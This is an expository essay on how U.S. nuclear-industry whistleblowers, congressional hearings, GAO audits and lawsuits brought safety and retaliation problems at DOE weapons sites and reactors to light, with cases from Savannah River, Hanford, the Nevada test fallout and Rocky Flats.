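The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 88 allegations of retaliation at reactor sites between January 2022 and June 2026. It counts only those in which the worker had made a basic case. Twelve came from the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia.

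### DOE's procedure for contractor employees

DOE adopted its own procedure in 1992, known as Part 708 after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. As GAO described it in 2016, a contractor's employee had 90 days to file a complaint, half the time Section 211 allows. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigated if the employee asked it to, and one of its judges held a hearing. The burdens of proof were the same as under Section 211.

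Part 708 protected some reports that Section 211 does not clearly cover. A worker could report fraud, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, even if it broke no rule. Reports to members of Congress were also protected. But a worker who claimed protection for reporting a violation of the law had to have reasonably believed that the violation was "substantial".

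The main weakness of Part 708 was its remedy. DOE could order a contractor to reinstate or pay a worker, but it did not have to, and the worker could not enforce an order in court. In 1998 a whistleblower with a DOE order for $300,000 asked a federal court to make DOE enforce it. The court dismissed the case, though it called Part 708 "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". DOE revised the rule the next year without fixing this problem.

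Since 2013 a law covering all federal contractors has offered a stronger alternative. A worker has three years to complain of retaliation, and DOE's inspector general investigates, so the worker can manage without a lawyer. If DOE finds retaliation, it must order a remedy, which the worker can enforce in court. If DOE refuses a remedy or takes more than 210 days, the worker can sue and get a jury trial.

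The new law began as a four-year pilot, and DOE had to try to write it into each contract. By 2016, six of the ten contractors GAO asked had not adopted it, including all five at Hanford. Only one worker had filed a claim under it by that May. DOE officials said it added little because Part 708 was already robust. Congress made the law permanent in December 2016, so although GAO now describes the pilot as expired, the law did not lapse.

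### GAO's 2016 review

GAO's account of these procedures comes from a two-year review requested by three senators, including Edward Markey, who had published the report on radiation experiments as a congressman in 1986. GAO's staff read the files of 87 Part 708 claims from ten large sites, filed between fiscal years 2009 and 2014. They visited Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River, interviewed officials and contractors, and checked how DOE measured workers' willingness to speak up. They warned that the 87 files might not be typical of all DOE sites.

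Many of the workers had struggled with the legal procedure. In a random sample of 30 complete files, GAO found that 22 of the workers did not appear to have a lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the contractors' 30 responses. DOE usually reimbursed contractors' legal costs unless the contractors lost, so the government often paid for their lawyers but not the workers'.

One worker complained that his employer had changed classified drawings of nuclear weapons without proper approval. DOE's hearings office dismissed his case because it found that his allegations, even if true, were not a protected report. The department's inspector general later confirmed his allegations about the drawings.

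DOE also rarely punished contractors. In 20 years it had issued two violation notices for retaliation, in 2005 and 2008. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the power to treat retaliation as a breach of nuclear safety rules, although it had done so in both cases. The federal investigation into Donna Busche's firing was inconclusive because two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mostly by claiming legal privilege.

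GAO's reviewers found that DOE's evidence about workers' willingness to speak up was often poor. Many contractors surveyed their own employees, and some surveys had response rates of only about 5 per cent. Contractors also interpreted the results generously. At Hanford's waste treatment plant, 63 to 74 per cent of respondents said they could raise concerns without fear, and the contractor called this a good result. DOE's independent reviewers asked the same workforce a similar question, got 72 to 80 per cent, and judged that the area needed attention. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* reports that Diane LoFaro, who helped lead GAO's team, objected to letting contractors assess themselves.

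DOE has carried out four of GAO's six recommendations, including a rule change in January 2017 that lets it fine contractors for retaliating against workers who report nuclear safety problems. But it acted slowly, and Senator Grassley complained that three of the six were still open after nearly eight years. DOE never fully assessed the pilot, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented. The last recommendation, for regular independent checks on whether workers feel able to speak up, is still open. DOE carried out 11 safety assessments in the 2025 fiscal year and planned to publish lessons from its work on safety surveys in 2026.

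Tom Carpenter, the lawyer who had helped Hanford's whistleblowers, thought these recommendations relied too much on DOE reforming itself. In a statement from his group, Hanford Challenge (2016), he asked Congress to add punitive damages and let workers go straight to a jury. The case for punitive damages is fairly strong when an employer stands to gain a lot from silence. Bechtel could have lost a fee of about $5 million, or $6 million according to Berzon, if it missed its deadline on the mixing problem. Either sum is far more than a year or two of one engineer's back pay. But larger awards would encourage weak claims, and they wouldn't have much effect unless DOE stopped reimbursing contractors.

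### Why so few workers win

OSHA publishes the results of its investigations under each law. The table gives its decisions for the 2018 to 2023 fiscal years.

| Result | Section 211 claims | Share | Share under all laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the claim | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| The two sides settled | 43 | 27% | 24% |
| OSHA dismissed the claim | 91 | 57% | 57% |
| The worker withdrew | 17 | 11% | 16% |
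| The worker moved the case to federal court | 6 | 4% | 2% |
| Total | 159 | 100% | 100% |

Nuclear workers do about as well as other whistleblowers, so the low success rate is unlikely to be due to anything specific to Section 211. The figures cover only OSHA's investigations, and some workers whose complaints OSHA rejected may have later won before a judge. A settlement may mean that the worker had a strong case or that the employer paid a small sum to end a weak one.

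Many of the 91 dismissed claims were probably weak. Filing is free, and a worker who loses a job soon after a dispute with a manager may sincerely but wrongly blame the dispute. The test under Section 211 is also fairly easy to meet, since workers need only show that their report contributed to the punishment. But employers facing strong evidence have good reason to settle, which removes some of the best claims before OSHA can uphold them.

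Poor investigations could produce the same figures. Common Dreams' *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (2010), an advocacy group's press release, reports that the Labor Department's inspector general found 80 per cent of OSHA's whistleblower investigations inadequate. Many had skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. That finding is old, but investigators' workloads have recently grown. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA took on 3,352 complaints in 2025 under all the whistleblower laws it enforces, compared with a yearly average of 3,027 from 2018 to 2023.

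The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of those 114 employees to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. That office would take over every whistleblower law, including Section 211, except the general one on workplace safety. ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts* reports that OSHA's whistleblower funding would fall by 25.9 per cent, though the move may account for some of that cut. A specialised office could handle nuclear claims better, but its staff would also have to enforce civil rights laws.

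The number of claims is as hard to interpret as the success rate. OSHA received 31 Section 211 complaints in 2018 and 13 in 2023. It would receive ten complaints if employers punished ten workers and all of them complained, or if employers punished a hundred and ninety were too frightened to complain, missed the deadline or had never heard of the law. A rise is also ambiguous. The extra reports from Saint Lucie in 2024 came when some employees there were afraid to raise concerns with their managers, but they also suggest that people at the plant still trusted the NRC enough to contact it.

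GAO found one case in which fear is the more likely explanation for a drop in reported concerns. A contractor at a DOE site used FOIA to obtain records of an employee's dealings with the department's employee concerns office, then warned its staff at a meeting not to take concerns there. Reports from its employees fell sharply. The DOE official who ran the office told GAO that "if I had a concern, I would not use it".

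## Congressional hearings and government auditors

Section 211 can compensate a worker who loses a job for reporting a hazard, but it does not make the hazard public, as congressional committees can. At a hearing in September 1988, two committees released a list of 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River, the oldest from 1957, and the weapons plants stayed in the national news for the next three months. DOE had already shut down the reactor that prompted the hearing, and Congress had already passed the law creating an outside safety board, so neither step can be credited to the hearing.

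### What a committee can do

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness, and anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. Reporters, by contrast, can only ask for documents, and FOIA requesters have to sue if an agency refuses. Agencies also cannot use FOIA's exemptions against a committee, so its members and cleared staff can often see classified papers. According to the Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989), staff of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, working partly from previously secret documents, reported that officials had known since the late 1940s that radiation releases endangered workers at the weapons plants and had decided not to tell them.

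These powers belong to committees, not to individual members. Patsy Mink had no committee's support when she asked President Nixon for the Cannikin papers, so she had to sue like anyone else. The majority party runs the committees, so a change of majority can decide whether a subject gets a hearing. Subpoenas are also slow to enforce. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has generally declined when an official was following the president's orders. Committees get most of what they want by negotiating, which is easier because agencies depend on Congress for their budgets.

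Hearings also put officials on the record. Lying to a committee is a crime, and a published transcript makes it easy to spot a later change of story. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they reveal at a hearing, but not whoever leaked it to them. Agencies sometimes ask a committee to withhold information. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history, recounts that in 1986 the NRC asked a House subcommittee not to disclose details of 151 accidents at nuclear facilities in 14 foreign countries.

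Few legislators have the time or training to work out what went wrong in a reactor, so they ask GAO to investigate. Its auditors can read an agency's files, interview its staff and contractors, and spend months on one question. According to Offenhauer, GAO wrote 21 reports on safety in the weapons complex between 1979 and 1987 for Senator John Glenn of Ohio and other members. But GAO can only recommend changes, and for years DOE resisted its calls for outside oversight.

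### The fallout hearings of 1979

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC set off about 100 nuclear explosions in the open air in Nevada, and fallout drifted over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The agency assured residents they were in no danger. In 1979 a House subcommittee investigated what officials had known at the time. It held hearings in the region and in Washington, took evidence from residents and examined the AEC's records.

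The subcommittee's report, *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs* (1980), concluded that the government had disregarded and suppressed evidence that fallout was harming sheep and people. These findings became public more than 25 years after thousands of sheep died in 1953. The hearings gave the ranchers new evidence to reopen a lawsuit they had lost in the 1950s, but could not establish that fallout had caused any particular resident's cancer.

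Unlike a newspaper, Congress could have acted on these findings itself, but it took until 1990, eleven years after the hearings, to create a compensation programme for people who had lived downwind.

### The restart of P-reactor

In April 1988 DOE shut down P-reactor at Savannah River to check whether it could withstand an earthquake. The reactor made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of nuclear warheads. About half of any stock decays every 12 years, so the warheads need regular refills. DOE expected the checks to take two weeks, but they took four months. During that time some of the tritium in the reactor decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and makes a chain reaction harder to sustain.

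Peach (1988), a senior GAO official, described what happened next in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River, S.C.* His staff had reconstructed the events almost hour by hour at the request of two committees. On 7 August operators began withdrawing the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction. An engineer at Du Pont, the company that ran the plant, had predicted how far the rods would have to move before the reaction could sustain itself, but the calculation left out the helium. The operators passed the predicted point without starting a self-sustaining reaction. The discrepancy was about one and a half times larger than any previously recorded at the plant. The operators kept going without working out why, and two days later the reactor lost so much power that they had to shut it down.

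DOE's local office approved a second attempt the same day. GAO found that nobody there had checked Du Pont's explanation or spoken to the physicist who had produced it. The head of the office's safety branch told the auditors that his group lacked the expertise to verify the explanation. Six days later, DOE learned that the helium accounted for only about half of the discrepancy.

On 10 August, after the second start, the reactor's power rose by 2 per cent or less and an operator corrected it immediately. DOE did not hear about this until the next day. A team from DOE headquarters recommended a shutdown on 15 August, then withdrew its advice because, it told GAO, it was under pressure to agree with the rest of the department. Two days later Du Pont proposed shutting down the reactor and the local office agreed.

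### The leaked list and the joint hearing

Robert Alvarez, who had earlier brought the radiation experiments to Edward Markey's subcommittee, was one of the people investigating the restart for Glenn's committee. He already knew a good deal about Savannah River because he had filed a FOIA request for its safety records after a 1980 meeting of activists and scientists. In *Savannah River*, Alvarez (2022) recalls that after an interview with DOE safety experts, someone slipped him a report summarising 30 major safety lapses and near misses at the plant's reactors. The committee made the report a centrepiece of its hearing the next day. Alvarez was writing more than 30 years later, and he does not name the person who gave him the report.

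The document was evidently a 1985 memo in which a plant supervisor, G. C. Ridgely, ranked the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" since 1957 for his superiors at Du Pont. Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* describes two of the worst. In 1960 operators restarting a reactor let its power rise more than 12 times faster than the safe rate. In 1970 two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations".

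In another Du Pont memo, the engineer Frederick Christensen, who was retiring in 1981, described how a foreman tried to stop a leak in 1965 by closing off a reactor's cooling water. A senior supervisor stopped the foreman, and Christensen wrote that "one trained man stood between us and disaster."

Glenn's committee held the hearing on 30 September 1988, jointly with a House subcommittee under Mike Synar of Oklahoma. Peach testified that P-reactor had never been out of control and that neither workers nor the public had been in danger. He was worried because the operators had not known this when they "forged ahead". The NRC's guidelines would have required a commercial plant to stop and find the cause. Savannah River's procedures gave no guidance on the problem, and DOE had been putting off better training for reactor staff since 1981. Peach also told the committees that the chairman of DOE's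 own safety advisory committee had first heard about the August events from a newspaper reporter.

Glenn went further than his auditor, saying, "This could have been another Chernobyl if they had guessed wrong," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. GAO's evidence gives this comparison only limited support. A sudden change in the reactor as large as the unexplained discrepancy would have caused serious damage, but the discrepancy came from an incomplete calculation, and a Du Pont superintendent had known of no way for such a change to happen suddenly.

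DOE responded that it had not known about the 30 incidents until its inspectors began looking into the August restart. Within about four days, by 4 October, assistant secretary C. Anson Franklin had acknowledged that Du Pont had reported the incidents to DOE and before that to the AEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' news-brief column *The Nation* (1988).

The first statement may not have been a deliberate lie. Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the AEC, told Physics Today that he did not recall hearing about many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, who had run the agency that came between the AEC and DOE, suspected that local officials had kept the reports to themselves. He thought they might have wanted to avoid blame, public alarm and doubts about whether the plant could produce enough material. If he was right, the people who spoke for DOE lacked information that others in the department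 had. That would explain the reversal, though it would still reflect badly on the department.

### Three months on the front page

The New York Times put the memo on its front page the day after the hearing. Lanouette (1994), in *Reporting on Risk*, counted more than 85 articles about the weapons complex in the paper by the end of December, 39 of them on the front page. That is about three front-page stories a week, though Alvarez remembers them as daily. The Los Angeles Times ran 46 articles, and the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal ran 21 each. The television networks' evening news programmes had not mentioned the weapons complex in 1988 until that October, when they carried 23 reports. Members of Congress entered seven of Keith Schneider's Times stories into the Congressional Record that month, according to its index.

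The 30 incidents only partly explain this attention. A year earlier, the National Academy of Sciences had warned that DOE and its contractors did not fully understand how the reactors would behave in a severe accident. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) covered that finding in a single paragraph. Markey's 1986 report on radiation experiments, which also came from a congressional committee, had drawn little coverage too.

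Lanouette, who worked at GAO but was giving his own views, thought the federal budget deficit and national security also made the story national. The deficit was a big subject in that year's presidential election, and DOE wanted far more money to repair its plants. Security was an issue because the United States could no longer make tritium with P-reactor shut. The Times had also been preparing a four-part series on the weapons plants before the hearing, so it had material ready.

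DOE itself had a reason to keep the hazards in the news. Lanouette reports that John Herrington, the Secretary of Energy, admitted using the disclosures to seek more money from Congress and the White House. The department, which had hidden these hazards when publicity threatened production, became much more open once disclosure might help it get money for repairs. By then the immediate danger had probably fallen, since none of the reactors was running.

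### Were they minor incidents?

Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, called the criticism "a bum rap". Forrest Remick, vice chairman of a committee that advised on the safety of the Savannah River reactors, gave the most detailed defence. Remick (1988), in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, compared the power increase of 10 August to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles an hour. He argued that the events on Ridgely's list were incidents rather than accidents, because none had caused a radiation injury. He also denied that anyone had covered them up.

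GAO's findings support Remick on the power increase. But his comparison does not address the failed start on 7 August, which was GAO's main concern.

His distinction between incidents and accidents is less convincing. He wrote that tripping on a rug is an incident and becomes an accident only if the person is hurt. By that test, two melted fuel rods are an incident as long as nobody is injured. The absence of injuries is evidence in Du Pont's favour, but a near miss can reveal a serious weakness. Remick's own committee evidently thought so, because Ridgely compiled the list after the committee had urged the plant's staff to learn from past events.

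Remick's best argument is the reporting record. Du Pont had sent DOE daily and monthly operating reports, and reports on reactor incidents twice a year for 20 years. Du Pont staff had presented Ridgely's list to the advisory committee in 1986 and later to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. DOE's admission of 4 October is consistent with this record, and Du Pont does not appear to have hidden these 30 incidents from the government.

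But DOE officials admitted that the department and its predecessors had withheld reports of serious accidents from the public. Du Pont did not always keep DOE informed either. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates* reports that the company waited from April to mid-December 1988 to disclose cracks in a pipe from another of the plant's reactors. A Du Pont spokesman called the April memo about the cracks an informal communication, though he conceded that it raised a "reporting issue".

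Remick thought Congress deserved some of the blame, because it had not paid to modernise the reactors and because politicians like to have a "whipping boy" in an election year. The hearing took place less than six weeks before an election, which may explain its tone and timing, but Du Pont itself had written the memo three years earlier.

### Why the reactors stayed shut

None of Savannah River's three remaining reactors ever returned to regular production. The original shutdown came six weeks before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have caused it, but it may have helped prolong it. *Radioactivity leaks into US river*, an article in the partisan weekly Green Left, describes a routine closure that stretched to three years once the hearing, local protests and press coverage had drawn attention to the plant's history.

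Physical problems would have delayed a restart anyway. The reactors were more than 30 years old, and Du Pont had found a significant number of cracks in their main cooling pipes. In January 1989 operators damaged the cooling system of K-reactor, the one DOE meant to restart first, by putting too much pressure on its pipes during a routine test. *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* (Peterson, 1989) reports that DOE's investigators mainly blamed the company's management. Westinghouse took over the plant that April.

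DOE kept trying to restart the reactors. In December 1988 Herrington still hoped to run K-reactor at low power by summer 1989, and in 1991 Physics Today reported that the Bush administration was insisting on a restart as a point of principle. But as the Cold War ended, the country needed fewer warheads and less new tritium. Publicity probably made it harder for DOE to restart the reactors before repairing them, but the cracked pipes and the shrinking arsenal are enough to explain most of the delay.

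### The safety board

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) dates the law that created the board to 29 September 1988, the day before the joint hearing. The leaked memo and the newspaper coverage therefore cannot have persuaded Congress to pass it.

In 1985 Senator John Glenn began investigating the uranium plant at Fernald, in his home state of Ohio, and his hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the surrounding valley over three decades. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 made other legislators pay attention. The Democrats won the Senate that autumn, Glenn became chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee, and in April 1987 he introduced a bill to create an outside oversight board. Witnesses at hearings that year described how the Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors had ignored their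 own advisers. A 1966 report calling for major safety reforms had stayed hidden for 21 years. By May 1987 DOE had conceded that it needed some kind of independent oversight.

The remaining argument was about how much power outside regulators should have over the weapons plants. One House bill would have let an outside administrator halt work at a dangerous plant, and another would have put the plants under the NRC. The NRC did not want the job because it had no experience of weapons production and valued the separation between civilian and military nuclear work. Defence officials feared that a strict regulator could stop the country from making weapons.

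Congress settled on a board of five experts whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board can investigate, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it cannot shut a plant. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must answer them but may reject them. Offenhauer writes that the secretary accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first 20 years. This suggests that having to reply in public puts pressure on DOE. However, the board commissioned her history, and accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out.

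### The 2014 Hanford hearing

A committee can invite a worker to testify, but it cannot guarantee that the worker will be heard or keep their job afterwards. Casey Ruud lost his job four months after testifying before a House subcommittee. In March 2014, the problem arose before the hearing began.

Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri called the hearing to examine whether contractors at Hanford's waste treatment plant were retaliating against employees. According to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Whistleblowers*, the subcommittee informally invited Donna Busche and Walter Tamosaitis, who had both lost their jobs at URS, but its senior Republican blocked the invitations. Newstalk 870's *Congressional Committee to Examine Claims of Retaliation Against Hanford Whistleblowers* identifies him as Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and adds that he also blocked the lawyer Tom Carpenter.

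McCaskill heard the three of them at an "unofficial" roundtable beforehand. Government Executive's *Energy Department, Contractor Faulted for Handling of Whistleblowers* (2014) attributes this arrangement to the continuing lawsuits and to disagreement over whether Busche and Tamosaitis had proved they were whistleblowers. It is reasonable to worry that a hearing can give one side in a lawsuit a platform, and URS denied firing either of them wrongfully. But Tamosaitis had testified before the same subcommittee in 2011, while already in a legal dispute with URS, and the companies accused of retaliation could also send witnesses in 2014.

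The U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site* (2014), lists four witnesses, two from DOE and one each from URS and Bechtel. An appendix contains written statements from Tamosaitis and Carpenter, and Carpenter's runs to about 160 pages with its attachments. The subcommittee therefore had written evidence from both men, but it lost the chance to question them under oath and to have them answer the companies in the same session.

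The hearing had other problems. It opened at 11:12, 18 minutes before the Senate was due to start voting. The DOE officials would not sit at the same table as the contractors, which meant questioning them separately. McCaskill acknowledged that nobody in the room could settle the technical dispute about the plant's safety. She wanted to know whether employees could raise such disputes without losing their jobs.

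DOE had asked its inspector general to investigate Busche's dismissal. McCaskill asked Matt Moury, a DOE official, what the department could do if the investigation found retaliation. "I don't know exactly what those actions would be," he replied, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE Asks IG to Investigate WTP Safety Manager Termination*. The investigation was inconclusive, so DOE never had to decide.

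## Lawsuits and criminal investigations

Utah ranchers who blamed bomb tests for killing their sheep could sue without waiting for Congress to investigate. They did so in 1955, 24 years before the House hearings on fallout, and the lawsuit let them demand government documents and question government scientists. They lost, and the judge later concluded that the government had deceived him. Lawsuits and a criminal investigation over the following decades produced a great deal of evidence about the tests and the weapons plants, but some of it stayed hidden from the public because judges can seal documents and the two sides can agree to keep a settlement secret.

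### What a court can open and close

During discovery, the stage before a US civil trial, each side has to give the other evidence about the dispute. Lawyers can demand documents, send the other side written questions (interrogatories), and question witnesses in person, with all answers given under oath. Unlike a FOIA request, discovery reaches a private contractor's own files. But plaintiffs can get only material relevant to their claim, and the government can refuse to produce military secrets.

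Criminal investigators can get a search warrant if they persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They can then arrive unannounced and take records before anyone has time to alter them.

The public may see little of what either process uncovers. Lawyers usually exchange documents privately, and a judge can seal court filings or forbid lawyers to share what they receive. Sometimes this is reasonable, for example to protect medical records. Most suits settle before trial, so the witnesses never testify in open court. A company that fears publicity may offer more money in return for secrecy, and a plaintiff with medical bills has good reason to accept.

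### The Utah sheep

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven nuclear devices in Nevada while 11,710 sheep were grazing within 160 miles of the site. By the end of the summer 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs had died. Judge Sherman Christensen tried the ranchers' case, *Bulloch v. United States*, without a jury in 1956. He thought the AEC had been negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to locate the flocks. But the ranchers also had to prove that fallout had killed the sheep. The government's experts blamed drought, malnutrition and disease, and two of the three experts who had first suspected radiation appeared to have changed their minds.

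The ranchers' lawyer, Dan Bushnell, alleged a cover-up. Judge Christensen asked whether Bushnell really wanted him to believe that the investigators were not giving their honest opinion, and Bushnell said he did. Christensen ruled for the government.

The ranchers returned to Christensen in 1981 with evidence from the congressional hearings. His second opinion, *Bulloch v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 1982), describes how the government had prepared for the first trial. Leo Bustad, a scientist at Hanford, had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes and reported the results to the AEC in 1952. In one group of nine lambs, four were stillborn and the rest weighed about half as much as normal. A vet who examined the Utah flocks in 1953 said most of the lambs were born dead and about half the normal size. The ranchers never saw Bustad's lamb report. They received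 a later paper in which he wrote that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage he had seen in his experiments. That paper mentioned the lamb report only in its references.

Christensen also found that the government had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an army veterinarian who was helping its lawyers, sent a "model letter" to Robert Thompsett, a veterinarian who had blamed radiation for the deaths. Thompsett signed the letter, which withdrew that opinion, with minor changes. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone had concluded that fallout was a possible cause, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "has now concluded" this. Christensen called the answer deliberately evasive and untrue, because another veterinarian, Robert Veenstra, had apparently never changed his mind.

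The judge ruled that the government had committed a fraud on the court, and he ordered a new trial. He did not decide whether fallout had killed the sheep, and he did not find a conspiracy among senior officials. He thought the people involved had wanted to keep the courts from interfering with the testing programme.

The new trial never took place, because the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Utah and neighbouring states, reversed Christensen by five votes to two in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). The majority held that the ranchers had been able to get all the evidence in 1956 and had chosen how to use it. They had the vets' early reports and could have traced Bustad's experiments from his paper. The government's experts had also considered the thyroid the best test of radiation damage, and the Utah ewes' thyroids looked normal. The majority added that fraud on the court meant corrupting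 the court itself, which did not include lying to an opponent or even perjury. The two dissenters replied that government lawyers were officers of the court, and that Christensen, who had watched the witnesses at both trials, was better placed to decide whom to believe.

The majority was right that the ranchers already had the early reports, as Christensen himself acknowledged. But the government's answer had led them to think that questioning those vets would hurt their case. Under the majority's reasoning, a party also benefits from giving a misleading answer whenever the other side might have found the truth elsewhere. In the 1950s, the AEC employed or paid most of the people who could have told the ranchers which details mattered.

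Because of the reversal, Christensen's finding of fraud has no legal force, but his opinion made public the letters and memos he based it on. Nobody outside the government had seen them at the first trial.

### Allen v. United States and the 1990 law

People who lived downwind of the tests sued in August 1979. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the 1,192 plaintiffs' claims as a sample. *Allen v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 1984) records that he heard 98 witnesses over three months in 1982 and received newly declassified AEC memos. He ruled for nine of the plaintiffs and against fourteen, leaving one claim undecided. One successful claim concerned Sheldon Nisson. Andersen's *Atomic Test Case* reports that he was five when the tests began, that his family used to watch the explosions from their home in Utah, and that he had died of leukaemia by the time the tests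 ended.

Jenkins also found out why some evidence was missing. For example, the AEC had decided not to test local milk to avoid arousing "public concern". An ordinary records request might have shown that no milk results existed, but it took a trial to establish why.

The government appealed, and in *Allen v. United States* (1987) the Tenth Circuit overturned the judgments for all nine plaintiffs. The law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence makes an exception for "discretionary functions", which are decisions that involve a policy judgment. The exception applies even if officials decided carelessly. Jenkins had thought it protected only high-level decisions, but after his ruling the Supreme Court held in another case that an official's rank did not matter. The appeals court agreed that the AEC could probably have made better safety plans, but the plaintiffs had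 not shown that anyone at the test site had disobeyed the plans it did make.

This discourages agencies from writing specific safety rules. An agency can be sued if its staff break such a rule, but usually not if it left the matter to their judgement.

One of the appeals judges, Monroe McKay, agreed with the result but thought the evidence fully supported Jenkins's findings on negligence and cancer. He wrote that only Congress could help the victims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988. A federal task force had recommended that the government accept responsibility for a small number of deaths and illnesses, but according to Stranaham, the White House disbanded it before the trial.

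Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in October 1990. In it, Congress apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in specified counties during the tests and later developed certain cancers. Uranium miners could receive $100,000. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which had been the hardest part of the lawsuit. The defeat in *Allen* probably strengthened the case for the law by showing that the courts would not award compensation, but residents had been lobbying Congress since before the trial.

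### The sealed report in the Hanford case

Hanford's neighbours began suing around 1990, after DOE released the site's monitoring reports. They sued the contractors that had run the plants, because a claim against the government would probably have failed, as *Allen* did. But the government had agreed to cover the contractors' costs, so it still had a strong interest in the outcome.

To win, each plaintiff needed an estimate of the radiation they had received. The estimates came from the government's $27 million dose study. In 1994 Judge Alan McDonald's court brought in Thomas Pigford, a Berkeley nuclear engineer accepted by both sides, to review the study. Pigford concluded that it was flawed and might underestimate people's doses. McDonald sealed Pigford's report.

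In her interview for the Nuclear Museum, Karen Dorn Steele recalled that one of the lawyers in the case read the report to her over the phone. She then called Pigford, who was surprised to hear that it was under seal. The Spokesman-Review published his conclusions on 20 January 1995. The newspaper and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked McDonald to unseal the report, but he refused, saying it would become public eventually.

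McDonald had also barred the plaintiffs' lawyers from seeking documents about the dose study until the mid-1990s, so that the scientists could finish it undisturbed. Protecting researchers from lawyers' demands while they work is reasonable, but taxpayers had paid for this study, and thousands of people who had not sued were relying on it to learn how much radiation they had received.

Documents that the lawyers later obtained gave the public another reason to want an independent check, because they showed that the government had set up a dose study partly to defend itself in court. The Justice Department first dismissed the study as useless "public relations", but changed its mind after someone sued for damages, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Jury rejects Rhodes' lawsuit*. The government's motive does not prove that the scientists distorted their results, but the National Academy of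 Sciences and the study's own advisory panel were among those who later criticised its reliability.

Dorn Steele thinks the low dose estimates may also explain why a separate $21 million study found no link between Hanford's releases and thyroid disease. Errors that varied from person to person could have hidden a link, but halving everyone's dose would not have, because people with higher doses would still have had more disease. A low estimate harms an individual plaintiff's case more directly, because the plaintiff has to show that radiation more likely than not caused the illness. The jury that rejected the claim of Shannon Rhodes, who had thyroid cancer, heard about the thyroid study but not about the dispute over the doses.

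The case moved slowly. In 1998 McDonald threw out the testimony of all the plaintiffs' experts, and an appeals court restored it in 2002. Tom Foulds, a plaintiffs' lawyer, then discovered that McDonald had bought land near Hanford and certified that it was free of contamination to get a federal loan. McDonald denied wrongdoing but stepped down in March 2003, after 13 years on the case. He said a fresh start might be worth "the wasted decade of time and study", according to The Seattle Times' *U.S. judge pulls out of lawsuit on Hanford radiation* (2003).

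In 2005 a jury found that Hanford's releases had caused the thyroid cancers of two plaintiffs. Deborah Clark, who also had thyroid cancer, asked for an early trial in 2010. The new judge refused, and Clark died the following year. By the time the case ended in October 2015, all of the roughly 3,000 plaintiffs had settled or dropped out, many without receiving any money, according to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Downwinders Case Ends After Decades In Court* (2015).

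The terms of the final settlement are secret, but much of the evidence is public. Foulds gave his office's files to the University of Washington Libraries, where anyone can read them. The page numbers stamped on the DOE documents run past 218,000, compared with about 19,000 pages in the 1986 release. Some may be duplicates, but the lawsuit produced far more pages than the original records requests.

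### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, the plutonium trigger plant near Denver. They got in by arranging to brief the plant's managers about a supposed terrorist threat. They suspected that the Department of Energy (DOE), which owned the plant, and its contractor, Rockwell, had broken environmental law. The FBI's sworn application for the search warrant became public within days. It quoted an internal DOE memo from 1986 that acknowledged that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal.

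A grand jury spent more than two years examining the evidence. In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury had wanted to indict several people from Rockwell and DOE. Prosecutors argued that the evidence against individuals was too weak and that DOE's culture had encouraged the violations. The charges did not include the FBI's most dramatic suspicion, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night.

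The plea agreement guaranteed the government a conviction and a large fine, but it also meant that there would be no trial at which witnesses testified in public. Grand jury evidence is secret by law, partly to protect people who are investigated but never charged, since they would have no trial at which to clear their names if the evidence became public. In this case the secrecy also protected the prosecutors' decision from scrutiny.

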